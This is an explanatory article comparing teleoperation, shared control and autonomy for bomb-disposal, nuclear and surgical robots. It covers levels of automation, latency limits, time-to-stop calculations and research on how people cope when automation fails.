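# When teleoperation is easier to oversee than autonomy in hazardous robotic work

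## Three ways to control a robot, and what overseeing it requires

In teleoperation, a person controls a machine from a distance. It dates from the mid-1940s, when Raymond Goertz developed the first arm that followed the movements of an operator's hand. People still rely on it for much of the hazardous work done with robots, such as bomb disposal and clearing damaged nuclear plants, and surgeons use a form of it to steer instruments inside a patient from a console. In autonomy, software commands the movements instead. Many systems mix the two, and the choice of mix determines how well a person can oversee the work. A robot is often easier to oversee when a person controls it than when software does, but this depends on conditions that can be checked.

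Suppose a tracked robot has stopped a metre from a suspect package, and its arm must lift the flap so that a camera can look inside. Under teleoperation, a technician in a van two hundred metres away watches video from the robot and moves a hand controller, and the gripper moves and stops with her hand. Under supervised autonomy, she clicks on the flap in the video, and software plans a path and drives the joints along it while she watches with a stop button in reach. Under full autonomy, the team sends the robot to open the package and photograph the contents, and gets the photographs some minutes later. Software chooses the flap, the path and the force, and nobody is watching who could intervene in time.

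### Who closes the loop

The modes differ in who or what closes the control loop, the repeated cycle of measuring where the arm is, comparing that with where it should be, and sending a correction. In teleoperation, a technician closes the loop by watching the arm on camera and correcting its position by hand. If she lets go of the controls, the corrections stop.

In supervised autonomy, the computer closes the control loop many times a second, and a person forms a slower loop around it by setting goals and intervening when something looks wrong. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer whose vocabulary much of the field has adopted, called this supervisory control. The article *Supervisory control* quotes his strict definition, in which people give instructions intermittently to "a computer that itself closes an autonomous control loop". Full autonomy removes the person's loop or makes it too slow to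 matter, though people may still have planned a great deal beforehand. *Task-Level Authoring for Remote Robot Teleoperation* places the Mars rovers, which operators program every day for a full day of autonomy, at the far end of the range. No one on Earth can intervene while a rover's wheel is slipping.

In shared control, which lies between teleoperation and supervised autonomy, a person and software shape the same movement at the same time. The technician steers the arm, while software filters hand tremor out of her commands or blocks a movement that would drive the robot's elbow into a wall. She is still an operator because her commands produce the motion, whereas a supervisor watches a machine that commands its own movements.

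A robot may change control modes several times during a single job. In *Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots*, Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2021) found that robots performed better in navigation tasks when operators could switch between manual driving and autonomous navigation than when the mode was fixed. When software could also initiate the switch, the operator and the software competed for control in an experiment with a physical robot. Anyone overseeing such a system has to know which mode it is in before judging what it is doing.

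Sources define these terms differently. The National Research Council's *Telerobotics* (1995) used "telerobot" for any robot that a person controls from a distance, however autonomous, but noted that Sheridan distinguished continuous manual control from partial autonomy under supervision. ISO (2021) classes a teleoperated manipulator as a "robotic device", a mechanism that lacks some characteristics of a robot. A specification for a "teleoperated robot" may therefore leave unclear whether a person or the machine controls the arm's movements.

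### Two numbered scales

Engineers often describe a system by its place on a scale of automation. The best-known scale has ten levels, summarized in the table, and comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a report on underwater vehicles and their manipulators.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person decides and acts |
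| 2 | Lists the available options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only when its program selects that |
| 10 | Decides and acts without reference to the person |

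Up to level 4, the person carries out every action. At level 5, the robot acts only with the person's consent. At level 6, the person has a limited time to veto an action, so the veto's value depends on how much they can grasp before the time runs out. From level 7 upwards, the person learns of an action after it has begun.

The scale has two gaps when applied to a robot arm. It describes who chooses an action, so it has no natural place for shared control, in which two sources of command blend into one movement and nobody chooses between options. It also leaves out whether anyone is watching. The same level 7 machine is an example of supervised autonomy when a person watches it with a working stop button, and of full autonomy when nobody does.

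Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017), in *Medical robotics*, proposed six levels for robots that treat patients, and these follow movement more closely. At Level 0 the robot only follows the user's commands. This includes a surgical robot that scales down the surgeon's hand movements, because the output represents the motion the surgeon wanted. At Level 1 the surgeon keeps continuous control, but the robot adds guidance, such as a software boundary that the instrument cannot cross. At Level 2 control becomes discrete. For example, the surgeon marks where a row of stitches should go, then monitors the robot as it sews and steps in if needed. At Level 3 the robot generates strategies, and a person selects or approves one. At Level 4 the robot makes medical decisions under a qualified doctor's supervision, much like a surgical trainee. At Level 5 the robot performs an entire operation alone,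 which Yang and colleagues called science fiction. The surgical robots that regulators have cleared are mostly well below that level.

The step from Level 1 to Level 2 matters most for oversight, because at Level 2 the person stops producing the motion and starts watching it. From Level 2 up, the level number is a poor guide to how closely anyone watches. Yang and colleagues describe a Level 3 surgical robot as able to perform a task "without close oversight", but a Level 4 robot as working under a doctor's supervision.

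### Four functions, each with its own level

A single number also doesn't show which part of the job the machine has taken over. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) addresses this by splitting a task into four functions: gathering information, interpreting it, deciding what to do, and acting. Designers can automate each function to a different degree.

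The level of automation can vary widely between the functions of a single robot, as in the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's bomb-disposal project, *EOD Robot Operator Assist* (EOD stands for explosive ordnance disposal). Much of the information gathering is automatic. A ring of small cameras assembles a panorama around the robot, and a camera and laser range finder on a movable mount let the operator focus on a particular object. The operator does the interpretation, working out which object in view is the suspect one. Deciding is split between the operator, who clicks on a target, and software, which plans the route to it. The robot drives itself, though the operator can take control at any time. If the operator then opens the package with a hand controller, acting returns to the lowest level of automation for the part of the job most likely to cause an explosion.

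Another robot's software might outline a probable detonator on the video but leave every movement to the technician. That robot is highly automated in interpreting but not in acting. Calling both machines "semi-autonomous" would hide the different ways they can go wrong, one by driving into something and the other by drawing the technician's attention to the wrong object. Automating the decision has its own effects on the people who must recover when the automation fails. Parasuraman and colleagues argued that automation changes what people do rather than merely replacing it, so a designer who automates one function should ask what the person is now doing with the others.

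### Four tests of overseeability

Work can be overseen if an identified person can see what the machine is doing, recognise a mistake, stop it before it causes harm, and establish afterwards what happened. A mode of control can do well on one of these and badly on another, so each is worth testing separately.

*Seeing.* A person may have complete command of an arm and still not know where it is. In *From Capstone to Combat Readiness*, an article for the US Air Force, Broughton described bomb technicians who struggle to judge depth from a flat video picture, so they watch shadows or fix zip ties to the gripper as feelers. An operator can also locate an object by touching it, but Tyczka, Wright and colleagues (2012) pointed out in *Study of high-definition and stereoscopic head-aimed vision for improved teleoperation* that an unintended nudge may cause a detonation. Seeing is the first thing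 oversight requires, and the technician reaching for the flap by hand can fail at it, even though that mode seems to give her the most control.

Operators can also lack a camera view for reasons unconnected with the robot. After a fire at a German chemical plant in November 2024, a team had to open a valve beside a damaged reactor that contained an explosive, shock-sensitive gas. *Lessons from the Field* (Lichtenfeld, Bark and colleagues, 2026) describes how operators more than 200 metres away drove a tracked robot to the valve with three on-board cameras and very little light. The team had planned to use an indoor drone for a second view of the manipulation, but abandoned the flight because radio signals did not carry far enough into the building. Although the operators could oversee the work only poorly, they opened the valve, helped by rehearsals on a similar valve and a custom-made tool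 with a loop of metal rope that tolerated inaccurate positioning.

Mistakes are easier to recognise in teleoperation, because the operator knows what she meant the arm to do and a departure from that is a mistake. A supervisor of autonomous software has to work out what it is about to do and whether anyone wanted that. Displays can narrow the gap. *Elicitation of trustworthiness requirements for highly dexterous teleoperation systems with signal latency* (Louca, Vrublevskis and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 13 people who work with remote machinery in nuclear maintenance, bomb disposal, underwater work and surgery. The nuclear operators gave high priority to a "ghost" image that shows a movement before the arm makes it.

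Even an operator who does exactly what she intends can do it to the wrong object. At the chemical plant, a member of the site's crisis team sat with the operators, confirmed that they had found the right reactor and helped them identify the correct valve. Across the interviews, a thorough engineering understanding of what the system can and cannot do was the highest-scoring requirement, at 2.54 out of 3. Surgeons were the exception, and were more willing to rely on the supplier's experts for that knowledge.

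*Stopping in time.* This test compares how long a fault takes to do harm once it becomes visible with how long the person and the machine together take to respond. A bomb-disposal operator told Louca and colleagues that when a robot opens a car door, its grip can slip as the door swings, leaving the operator less than a second to correct it. Over a wireless link with a delay of one to two seconds, the slip may be over before the operator sees it. No operator could correct it in time, even while driving the robot. An automatic reflex on the robot can respond sooner because it doesn't have to wait for signals to travel to the operator and back. The review *Robotic teleoperation in hazardous environments* (2026) describes grippers that detect slip and adjust their own grasping force while the operator steers by sight.

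*Reconstructing.* Suppose the arm knocks the package over. If the technician was driving, investigators have her recollection and whatever video the robot stored. At the chemical plant, the only video came from a low-quality dash cam. If software was driving, the computer can have logged each command with the time, the camera frame, the outline it classified as the flap and the force at the gripper, so investigators can replay the seconds before contact. This makes an autonomous job easier to reconstruct than a poorly recorded teleoperated one, but only if designers build the log, and they could log a hand controller too. A record of commands may also not explain why the software issued them. The surgeons in Louca and colleagues' interviews asked for systems that report the reasons for their decisions as well as their physical state.

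People can also review software before the robot runs it, which they cannot do with an operator's hand movements. A nuclear operator in the same interviews described pre-programmed arm movements that one person writes, a second reviews, and the site then releases as safe to use. A fully autonomous robot with perfect logs and well-reviewed software is still not overseeable in the sense used here, because no one is there to stop it.

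### Why people still drive hazardous robots by hand

Chiou and colleagues gave three reasons why robots in disaster response and nuclear work remain mostly teleoperated. The sites, such as partly collapsed buildings, are unstructured and keep changing. The work requires human judgement based on incomplete information, for example about whether a victim is alive. And industries where failure has severe consequences tend to distrust autonomous systems.

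*From traditional robotic deployments towards assisted robotic deployments in nuclear decommissioning* (Lopez Pulgarin, Hopper and colleagues, 2025) reports that design records in nuclear decommissioning are often incomplete or out of date, and that the contents of a sealed cell commonly differ from what the records list. It cites an estimate that uncertainty between preliminary plans and the work actually required reaches as much as 300%. Software that depends on a correct model of its surroundings is therefore at a disadvantage at these sites.

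Building sites pose a milder version of the same difficulty. *A human-in-the-loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics* (2026) compared teleoperated, semi-automatic and automatic control. The automatic mode performed best while targets, lighting and perception stayed well calibrated, which is evidence for autonomy as much as against it. The researchers then disturbed the lighting and blocked part of the camera's view, but they did not retest teleoperation under those conditions, so the study cannot show that a human operator would have coped better. *Toward Humanoid Robots in Construction* (2026) still judged that humanoid robots could not yet achieve reliable full autonomy on cluttered building sites. It recommended teleoperation for the near term, partly because operators' movements supply training data for later autonomous systems.

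Reliability is a separate matter from capability. *Challenges of telerobotics in a nuclear environment*, an older paper from the Belgian nuclear research centre, named the lack of proven reliability as a main reason why advanced robotics enters nuclear work so slowly, and added that only the simplest sensors survive intense radiation for a reasonable time. Lopez Pulgarin and colleagues report two rules of thumb for any deployment, "do not make the situation worse" and "do not get stuck", since a robot that nobody can retrieve becomes more radioactive waste. This caution outweighed the robots' capabilities at Fukushima Daiichi, the Japanese plant that suffered three meltdowns in 2011. Chiou and colleagues note that people drove the robots there entirely by hand, although the machines had various autonomous functions.

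None of this shows that anyone chose teleoperation because it was easier to oversee. Lichtenfeld and colleagues had a module with extra sensors and assistance software ready for their robot. They left it off because it needed a Wi-Fi link they could not set up over the distance in the time available, and its housing would not have withstood the corrosive air. They count going without the module as a loss. The robot took ten minutes to cover a short distance, and the operators had to proceed with extreme caution past obstacles the software might have helped them avoid.

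Sometimes, though, hand control is the purpose of the machine. The roboticist Robin Murphy's teaching site, Robotics Through Science Fiction, objects to treating teleoperation as failed autonomy, since much of disaster response and telemedicine consists of letting a person see and act somewhere else in real time. The nuclear operators whom Louca and colleagues interviewed were content for pre-programmed movements to carry the arm through free space, but wanted full control once it touched anything. One of them gave the example of screwing in a nut, where at the start "you need to find out if you've cross-threaded it", which an operator does by feel.

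## Checking whether delay leaves a person in control

Latency is the delay between an operator's command and the moment she sees its effect. It determines whether she can correct a movement while it is happening or only see how it ended. Touch feedback must also arrive in time, because she can feel that a nut has cross-threaded only if the resistance reaches her hand before she has turned it much further. Anyone choosing a control mode can measure latency before the job starts.

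### Where the delay comes from

*Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026) divides latency into the time taken to send a command, process it, move the robot and return the video. On a good line, the network can be the smallest part of the delay. In *Social implementation of a remote surgery system in Japan* (2021), Morohashi, Hakamada and colleagues linked two hospitals 150 km apart by commercial fibre and measured a delay of 92 milliseconds (ms) from the camera lens to the surgeon's screen. The camera and monitor took 29 ms, compressing and decompressing the video took 61 ms, and the 150 km of cable accounted for the remaining few. The team could not measure the delay of the command signals, so the full loop was longer than 92 ms.

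Distance accounts for more of the delay on longer routes. In an 18-patient trial, Tai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and reliability of telesurgery in China*, recorded a round-trip network delay of about 17 ms over 450 km and 53 ms over 2,200 km, while video encoding and display stayed near 20 ms each on every route. In *The Path to Global Equity in Surgical Care*, the delay averaged 164 ms for operations between Asia and the Middle East, a round trip of 28,000 km. A geostationary satellite link is slower still because the satellite orbits at 36,000 km and the signal has to go up and down in both directions, which alone takes almost half a second at the speed of light.

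The robot adds its own delay because motors and joints take time to follow a command. *ExtremControl* (2026) puts the practical minimum for one humanoid robot at about 50 ms from the operator's movement to the robot's. A buyer who asks a supplier only for the network latency may miss most of the delay.

### Why a delayed arm overshoots

Suppose an operator moves a gripper towards a target and slows down as the gap on her screen closes. With a delay, the screen shows the gripper further back than it is. She keeps going too long, passes the target, sees the overshoot late and corrects too far the other way.

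A simple model shows how this depends on the delay. Let *x* be the gap to the target and τ the latency, and suppose the operator moves at a speed proportional to the gap she sees:

d*x*/d*t* = −*k* · *x*(*t* − τ)

Suppose an operator moves a gripper toward a target at a speed proportional to the gap she sees, where *k* is the speed per unit of gap and τ is the delay. If *k*τ is below about 0.37, the gripper settles on the target without overshooting. Between 0.37 and about 1.57, it swings back and forth past the target, less each time, and above 1.57 the swings grow. An operator who closes the gap at 2 mm per second for each millimetre she sees (*k* = 2 per second) starts to overshoot at a delay of about 180 ms and loses control at about 790 ms. Halving *k* doubles both limits, but she takes about twice as long to reach the target.

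Those figures are only illustrative because real operators anticipate, but people do slow down in response to delay. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), people driving a mobile robot deliberately reduced speed when the delay rose from 200 to 300 ms, but still lost accuracy. Software can help by making the arm move less than the operator's hand, which lowers *k*. *Spatiotemporal Context-dependent Personalized Movement Compensation in Delayed Telemanipulation* (2026) reviews evidence that this reduces overshoot, but warns that a fixed setting doesn't account for differences in how delay affects operators.

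The loss of control can also be abrupt. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) reports a lane-following test in which every run finished at the lowest level of delay, but only one in ten finished at the highest. Because unstable runs ended early, the average error among finished runs made control look better than it was. The average error in a delay test is therefore of little use without the number of runs that finished.

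### Moving, then waiting

Operators have another way to avoid the swings. In the 1960s Sheridan and his colleague Ferrell gave people a simple manipulator with two directions of movement and a gripper, and delayed its response by up to 3.2 seconds. The operators made a move, stopped, waited to see the result, and then made the next one. They did this so consistently that Ferrell could predict how long a task would take. As Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, explains, the prediction needed only the length of the delay, the time the task took without it and the number of separate moves. Leaving out a short reaction time at each wait, it is roughly:

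time with delay = time without delay + (number of waits × delay)

A task that takes 10 seconds without delay and needs six waits would take about 31 seconds with a delay of 3.5 seconds.

Black, a student of Sheridan's, checked whether the rule held for an arm that could move and turn in every direction. Three subjects stacked blocks, moved a peg between holes and lowered a plate over a peg while watching a television picture delayed by 3.5 seconds. The strategy worked, and completion time again rose in proportion to the number of waits. The delay also increased the share of time spent on final positioning, which needs the most precision.

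Move-and-wait keeps the operator in control of the job because she sees the result of each move before starting the next, but she can't control a move already under way. The method is safe only if each move is too short to do damage if it goes wrong, and if the scene stays still while she waits. A block on a table will stay still, but a car door swinging out of the gripper will keep moving.

### How much delay is too much

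Most of the published limits come from surgical tasks on simulators or laboratory robots, and they range from 100 ms to 2 seconds.

*Determination of the latency effects on surgical performance* (2014) provides the most finely graded results. Sixteen medical students cut tissue and drove a needle on a simulator with delays from 0 to 1,000 ms, in steps of 100 ms. The delays came in random order, and nobody told the students which one they had. Completion times and instrument movement rose exponentially with delay, and errors rose too. All the students judged delays up to 300 ms safe, two-thirds to three-quarters accepted 400 to 500 ms, and fewer than a fifth accepted 800 ms or more. The paper calls delays up to 200 ms ideal and would allow 600 to 700 ms only for simple, low-risk procedures. Above that, it recommends that the distant surgeon give advice instead of operating. These limits are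 based partly on what the students felt was safe.

Perez, Xu and colleagues (2016) found similar results with surgeons in *Impact of delay on telesurgical performance*. They recruited 37 surgeons at robotics congresses and randomly assigned each to a delay between 100 and 1,000 ms. Each surgeon did a set of four exercises once without delay and then twice with it. Compared with their attempt without delay, the surgeons took longer at delays of 300 ms or more and made more errors at 500 ms or more. Few finished at delays above 700 ms.

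The 300 ms figure may be too high. The surgeons averaged 207 seconds on their first, undelayed attempt, but those with a 100 ms delay needed 156 seconds on their last, presumably because they had practised. A delay would show up as a slowdown only if it outweighed the gain from practice, so the comparison could have missed the effect of smaller delays.

Living tissue also moves, so the platform in *Maximum acceptable communication delay for the realization of telesurgery* (Nankaku, Tokunaga and colleagues, 2022) slid from side to side 12 times a minute. On it, 34 people did tasks such as moving sticks and rings between holes and rods, with delays from 0 to 300 ms. The median time to transfer the sticks rose from 27 seconds with no delay to 34 seconds at 100 ms and 42 seconds at 150 ms, and faults rose steeply between 200 and 300 ms. The team set the acceptable limit at 100 ms. Everyone worked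 through the delays from shortest to longest, so practice may have hidden part of the effect here as well.

At the other end, Korte, Nair and colleagues (2014) put the threshold at 1.5 to 2.0 seconds. In their study from the research institute SRI, *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, people guided an industrial arm along a path with delays of up to 2.5 seconds.

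Much of this spread arises because the studies define "threshold" differently. Nankaku and colleagues looked for the first clear slowdown, whereas Korte and colleagues looked for the point at which people stopped steering continuously and began alternating between moving and pausing. Pausing let people stay accurate, but they took longer. When the researchers imposed a pace to prevent the pauses, accuracy fell substantially at delays beyond 1.5 seconds, and some people could not finish in the 90 seconds allowed. A limit measured at the operator's own pace therefore does not show how much delay is tolerable when something else sets the pace, such as bleeding or a timer.

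Delay is especially harmful in fine work, according to *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, which describes tests with targets 2, 4 and 8 cm across. Movement in the scene leaves even less room for error. If the platform in Nankaku and colleagues' study swung smoothly by 1 cm to each side, its top speed was about 13 mm per second, so at a delay of 300 ms the target could be almost 4 mm from where the surgeon saw it.

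Experience helps, but it is less clear how much. Korte and colleagues found that experienced teleoperators did substantially better than novices. Nankaku and colleagues concluded that experienced robotic surgeons with a 100 ms delay could outperform less experienced people with none, but their figures at that delay don't show this. In the ring task, the five robotic surgeons took 41 seconds with the delay, and people who had never led an operation took 44 seconds without it, a difference that could be due to chance. In a rope task, surgeons trained only in ordinary keyhole surgery were faster without delay than the robotic surgeons were with it.

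Delay can slow work without causing injury, and few of these studies measured injury or anything like it. An exception is *Enhancing telesurgical safety with predictive digital twin synchronization*, which examined stitches that operators sewed remotely. Without assistance, tissue tore in 2 of 15 stitches at 600 ms and in 7 of 15 at 900 ms. When software used a simulated copy of the robot to compensate for the delay, the counts fell to 0 at 600 ms and 3 at 900 ms. The samples are small, but serious damage seems to begin at delays well above those that first slow people down.

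If a job has not had its own delay test, 200 ms is a reasonable limit for fine, continuous work in a still scene, and 100 ms if the target moves. Neither limit is a recognised safety standard. In *Remote telesurgery in humans*, Barba, Stramiello and colleagues (2022) reviewed eight papers covering 73 operations. They found reported delays from 28 to 280 ms and no consensus on what was safe. In *Latency thresholds in telesurgery*, Asif, Javaid and colleagues (2026) still thought clinical claims went beyond the evidence.

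### The trial that compared remote with local surgery

The best clinical evidence is a randomised trial by Wang, Xia and colleagues, *Reliability of urological telesurgery compared with local surgery*, published in The BMJ in January 2026. It enrolled 72 patients at five Chinese hospitals who needed removal of the prostate or part of a kidney. Half were assigned to a surgeon operating the robot from another city, 1,000 to 2,800 km away, and half to a surgeon in the same hospital. Every surgeon had done more than 500 robotic operations. The remote group used dedicated lines with mean round-trip network delays of 20.1 to 47.5 ms, and a local surgeon could take over from a second console in the patient's operating room.

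An operation counted as a success if it followed the planned steps without obvious injury to a large blood vessel or neighbouring organ, a switch to another method, or a postponement caused by system failure. The researchers decided in advance to call telesurgery "non-inferior" if its probability of success was no more than 0.1 below that of local surgery. They chose this margin by discussion because they had no earlier trial to guide them. The margin is wide, allowing up to one extra failure in every ten operations.

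Nine patients withdrew, four from the remote group and five from the local one, because they lacked confidence in the Chinese-made robot or in telesurgery. All 32 remaining remote operations succeeded, as did 30 of the 31 local ones. The other local operation counted as a failure because the team found a crushed cable before anaesthetising the patient and had to postpone by three days. After adjusting for differences between surgeons and estimating the missing results, the analysis put the probability of success 0.02 higher for telesurgery, with a 95% interval from 0.03 lower to 0.15 higher, which is well inside the margin.

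The result is encouraging, but 32 successes out of 32 are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 9%. The surgical teams judged success themselves and knew which group each patient was in, and the robot's manufacturer was one of the institutions behind the paper. Scientists quoted by Medical Brief said the findings did not yet show that telesurgery was as safe and effective as standard robotic surgery in routine practice.

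The trial also provides little evidence about the effects of delay. Tai and colleagues measured about 40 ms for video encoding and display on the same model of robot, which would put the total delay on the longest route at just under 90 ms, excluding the arm's own response time. The surgeons therefore worked with shorter delays than those at which most of the simulator studies found trouble. The trial supports teleoperation by experts over excellent connections with a colleague standing by, but gives no support for operating at 300 ms.

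The study also did not test autonomy. In both groups a surgeon steered the instruments from a console, and only the distance differed, so the results can't show whether hand control is safer or less safe than autonomous control.

### Time to stop and time to harm

A tool that moves at 50 mm per second travels 2.5 mm in 50 ms and 25 mm in 500 ms. In surgery the first distance may already matter, and the second could take the tool through a blood vessel. For a robot approaching a large valve in open space, 25 mm may be harmless. What counts is whether a person can stop the machine within the room available, and this applies as much to a supervisor who watches an autonomous arm as to an operator who steers one. The supervisor's condition is:

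time to notice + time to decide + time to transmit + time to stop < time to harm

The time to notice a fault is measured from when the fault begins at the robot, so it includes the time the picture takes to reach the supervisor. Suppose an autonomous arm misses its stopping point and heads for a pipe 60 mm away at 50 mm per second. The time to harm is 1.2 seconds. The table adds up assumed but plausible times for a supervisor on a nearby network, a supervisor on a satellite link that adds 0.3 seconds in each direction, and a safe stop. The safe stop is a fixed rule on the robot that halts the arm when it crosses a set boundary.

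| Step | Supervisor, nearby | Supervisor, by satellite | Safe stop on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture or sensor signal arrives | 0.10 s | 0.40 s | 0.01 s |
| Person notices | 0.40 s | 0.40 s | none |
| Person decides and presses stop | 0.30 s | 0.30 s | none |
| Stop signal reaches the motors | 0.05 s | 0.35 s | 0.01 s |
| Arm comes to rest | 0.10 s | 0.10 s | 0.10 s |
| Total | 0.95 s | 1.55 s | 0.12 s |
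| Travel at 50 mm/s | 48 mm | 78 mm | 6 mm |

The nearby supervisor stops the arm 12 mm short of the pipe, but the stop signal from the supervisor connected by satellite arrives after the arm has hit the pipe. Halving the speed doubles the time to harm to 2.4 seconds, which gives both supervisors enough time to stop the arm.

The time to notice is the least certain entry. Unlike an operator who is steering, a supervisor may be looking at another screen. If he takes 2 seconds to notice, his total rises to 2.55 seconds even on the nearby network, and slowing the arm to half speed no longer protects the pipe. Better signals can shorten this step. *Haptic Feedback Reduces Telesurgery Operators’ Reaction Times Compared to Conventional Stimulation* reports that operators reacted faster when they received a signal by touch.

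The calculation should use the longest delay the link is likely to produce, because the average can be low even on a link that regularly freezes. *A New Technological Approach to Robotic Telesurgery with Starlink* reports a pause of a few seconds every five minutes in a trial over satellite internet, possibly when the connection switched satellites. If each pause lasted 3 seconds, the pauses would add only about 15 ms to the average delay. Barba and colleagues found that most telesurgery papers give only an average delay and that none mention how much the delay varied.

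### When the link is slow or gone

An operator controlling a robot by hand has to wait out the delay repeatedly, while a supervisor who sends one goal to a capable robot waits once. With a delay of 3.5 seconds, the six waits in the earlier example take the operator 21 seconds in total, whereas the supervisor would wait only 3.5. Ferrell and Sheridan proposed supervisory control in 1967 partly for this reason.

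That advantage is in speed, and it does not by itself make the work easier to oversee. If the arm can do harm in one second and the supervisor's picture is two seconds old, he will see the harm too late to prevent it. The robot is then fully autonomous in practice, even if the arrangement is called supervised autonomy. A change of network can cause this even when the robot stays the same.

Hand control fails the same test when the bomb-disposal robot's grip slips from a car door before video of the slip can reach the operator. In such cases, it is better for software on the robot to make the movement, within narrow limits and with a safe stop that doesn't depend on the link. The person still chooses the goal and approves the plan beforehand, but the robot provides the protection during the movement.

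KeAi's *Geostationary Satellite Breaks Down Geographical Barriers in Ultra-Remote Robotic Hepatectomy* (2025) describes two successful liver operations performed over a satellite link with a delay of 632 ms. The surgeon steered but shared control with software, which predicted the effect of the delay and kept the arm's error to about 0.3 mm, compared with more than 2 mm with conventional methods. Two patients are too few to establish that this arrangement is safe. If the satellite link failed, the arms would automatically hold their position while a backup link started within 280 ms. Without this hold, an arm moving at 50 mm per second would travel 14 mm in that time.

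A link can also fail when latency is very low. *Clinical application of robotic telesurgery in the Brazilian public health system* (Artifon, Kfouri and colleagues, 2026) reports five operations over 5 km with a delay of about 12 ms. Near the end of the first, a cable beside the patient came loose and cut the surgeon off from the robot, although the network was still working. A surgeon at the bedside took over and finished the remaining ten minutes without harm to the patient. A latency check would not have found this fault, which the team could find only by disconnecting the robot in a rehearsal and watching what it did.

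Holding still was safe there because a surgeon was within reach. It may be unsafe when an arm is carrying a heavy load, or when a robot stops in a radioactive cell where nobody can fetch it. The fixed rule may then need to make the arm lower the load or the robot back out the way it came in. Delay can also rule out hand control at a site where software cannot do the task either. The team then has to change the job, for example by moving the operator closer behind a shield, laying a cable, or building a tool that works even when the arm is a few centimetres off.

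## Comparing errors in routine work and when automation fails

When the delay is short enough for a person either to drive a robot by hand or to supervise it, the choice depends on how often each mode goes wrong and how badly. A single error rate is not enough to decide, because software can be steadier than an operator on ninety-nine lifts and then make a mistake on the hundredth that no operator would have made.

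The comparison needs two figures. One is the rate of routine errors, the mistakes that occur while conditions stay within what the operator trained for or the designers allowed for. The other is the harm from automation failures, cases in which the software acts wrongly or stops because it has met something it cannot handle. For a single job:

expected harm = (routine errors × harm from each) + (automation failures × share that nobody catches × harm from each)

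In pure teleoperation the second part is zero because there is no automation to fail, although a camera or a motor still can.

Suppose a team has 100 packages to open. An operator driving the arm by hand knocks 4 of them. Supervised software knocks 1 and, in 2 other cases, misidentifies the edge of the package as the flap. An operator who touches a package by accident can let go at once, but software that has misidentified the edge keeps pulling. Suppose that does five times as much harm as a knock. If the supervisor stops the arm in only one of the two cases, the software makes half as many errors as the operator (2 against 4) but does more harm (1 + 5 = 6, against 4). If the supervisor stops it both times, the software's total harm falls to 1.

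The numbers are invented, but they show why a low error rate in routine work is weak evidence for automating a dangerous job. Safety also depends heavily on how well people cope after the software fails, and researchers can measure that only by causing failures on purpose.

### The same arm in normal and failed conditions

*Stages and Levels of Automation in Support of Space Teleoperations*, by Li and colleagues, compares errors in routine work with errors when automation fails. In the study, 36 people played a payload specialist moving a simulated robot arm in space to a series of targets. One program recommended camera views and another controlled the arm's path, and the researchers varied which stage of the work the programs took over. All the programs worked in some runs, while in others either the path control or a separate hazard-avoidance program failed.

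Each later stage of automation improved performance and lowered the participants' workload while the software was reliable, but performance suffered severely when the software failed. Li and colleagues took this as support for long-standing concerns about complacency, in which people stop checking software that is usually right, and automation bias, in which they follow its output over other evidence. They recommended a medium stage of automation, which helped enough in normal operation and avoided the worst outcomes in a failure.

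The hazard-avoidance failure also matters for shared control, where automation can fail while a person is steering the arm. An operator who has learned that software will stop the arm before it hits a wall may watch the elbow less closely. If that protection fails without warning, nothing blocks her routine errors, and she may be making more of them than if she had never had the protection.

### Eighteen experiments pooled

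Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. "DOA" stands for degree of automation, meaning how much of the sensing, interpreting, deciding and acting the software does. Their main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis led by Onnasch, which statistically pooled the results of 18 earlier experiments.

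The experiments measured such different things that the researchers could not average the results directly. Within each experiment, they ranked the versions of the automation from least to most automated, ranked people's results with each version, and calculated how well the two rankings matched. This measure, Kendall's tau, is +1 if every step up in automation went with a better result, −1 if every step up went with a worse one, and 0 if there was no consistent order. For workload, a negative figure means people had less to do.

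The table gives the averages and the figures for three of the experiments. "After a breakdown" means that the automation stopped completely and people had to resume the task by hand. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next.

| Experiment | Routine performance | Performance after a breakdown | Workload | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
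| Average of all with data | +0.51 | −0.34 | −0.24 | −0.29 |
| Telerobot | +0.32 | −0.41 | −0.78 | −0.63 |
| Space robot arm | +1.00 | no figure | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Life-support system | +0.91 | −0.82 | −0.91 | −0.71 |

The telerobot experiment published by Kaber, Onal and Endsley in 2000 is the closest of the 18 experiments to the choice between driving a robot and supervising one. The participants were students with no other task. With more automation, routine performance improved modestly and workload was much lower, but the students were less aware of the situation and did worse when they had to take over.

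The evidence that more automation improves routine performance is stronger than the evidence that it worsens performance when the automation fails. Sixteen experiments measured routine performance, and most found that it improved with more automation. Only nine tested people after a breakdown. In five of them performance fell as the degree of automation rose, in three there was practically no relation, and in one it improved. Tau also doesn't measure the size of the effect, so the average of −0.34 doesn't mean 34% more errors and can't be used as the failure term in a calculation of harm.

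### Where the damage starts

The meta-analysis also proposed a boundary between software that only helps people interpret a situation and software that also chooses or carries out the action. In the six experiments that compared the two, the benefit in routine work was larger (+0.68) and the loss after a breakdown was close to the maximum (−0.90). The researchers attributed this to people losing track of the situation when software chooses actions for them. They advised keeping people involved in deciding and acting wherever a takeover, the moment a person resumes control from the machine, has to go well.

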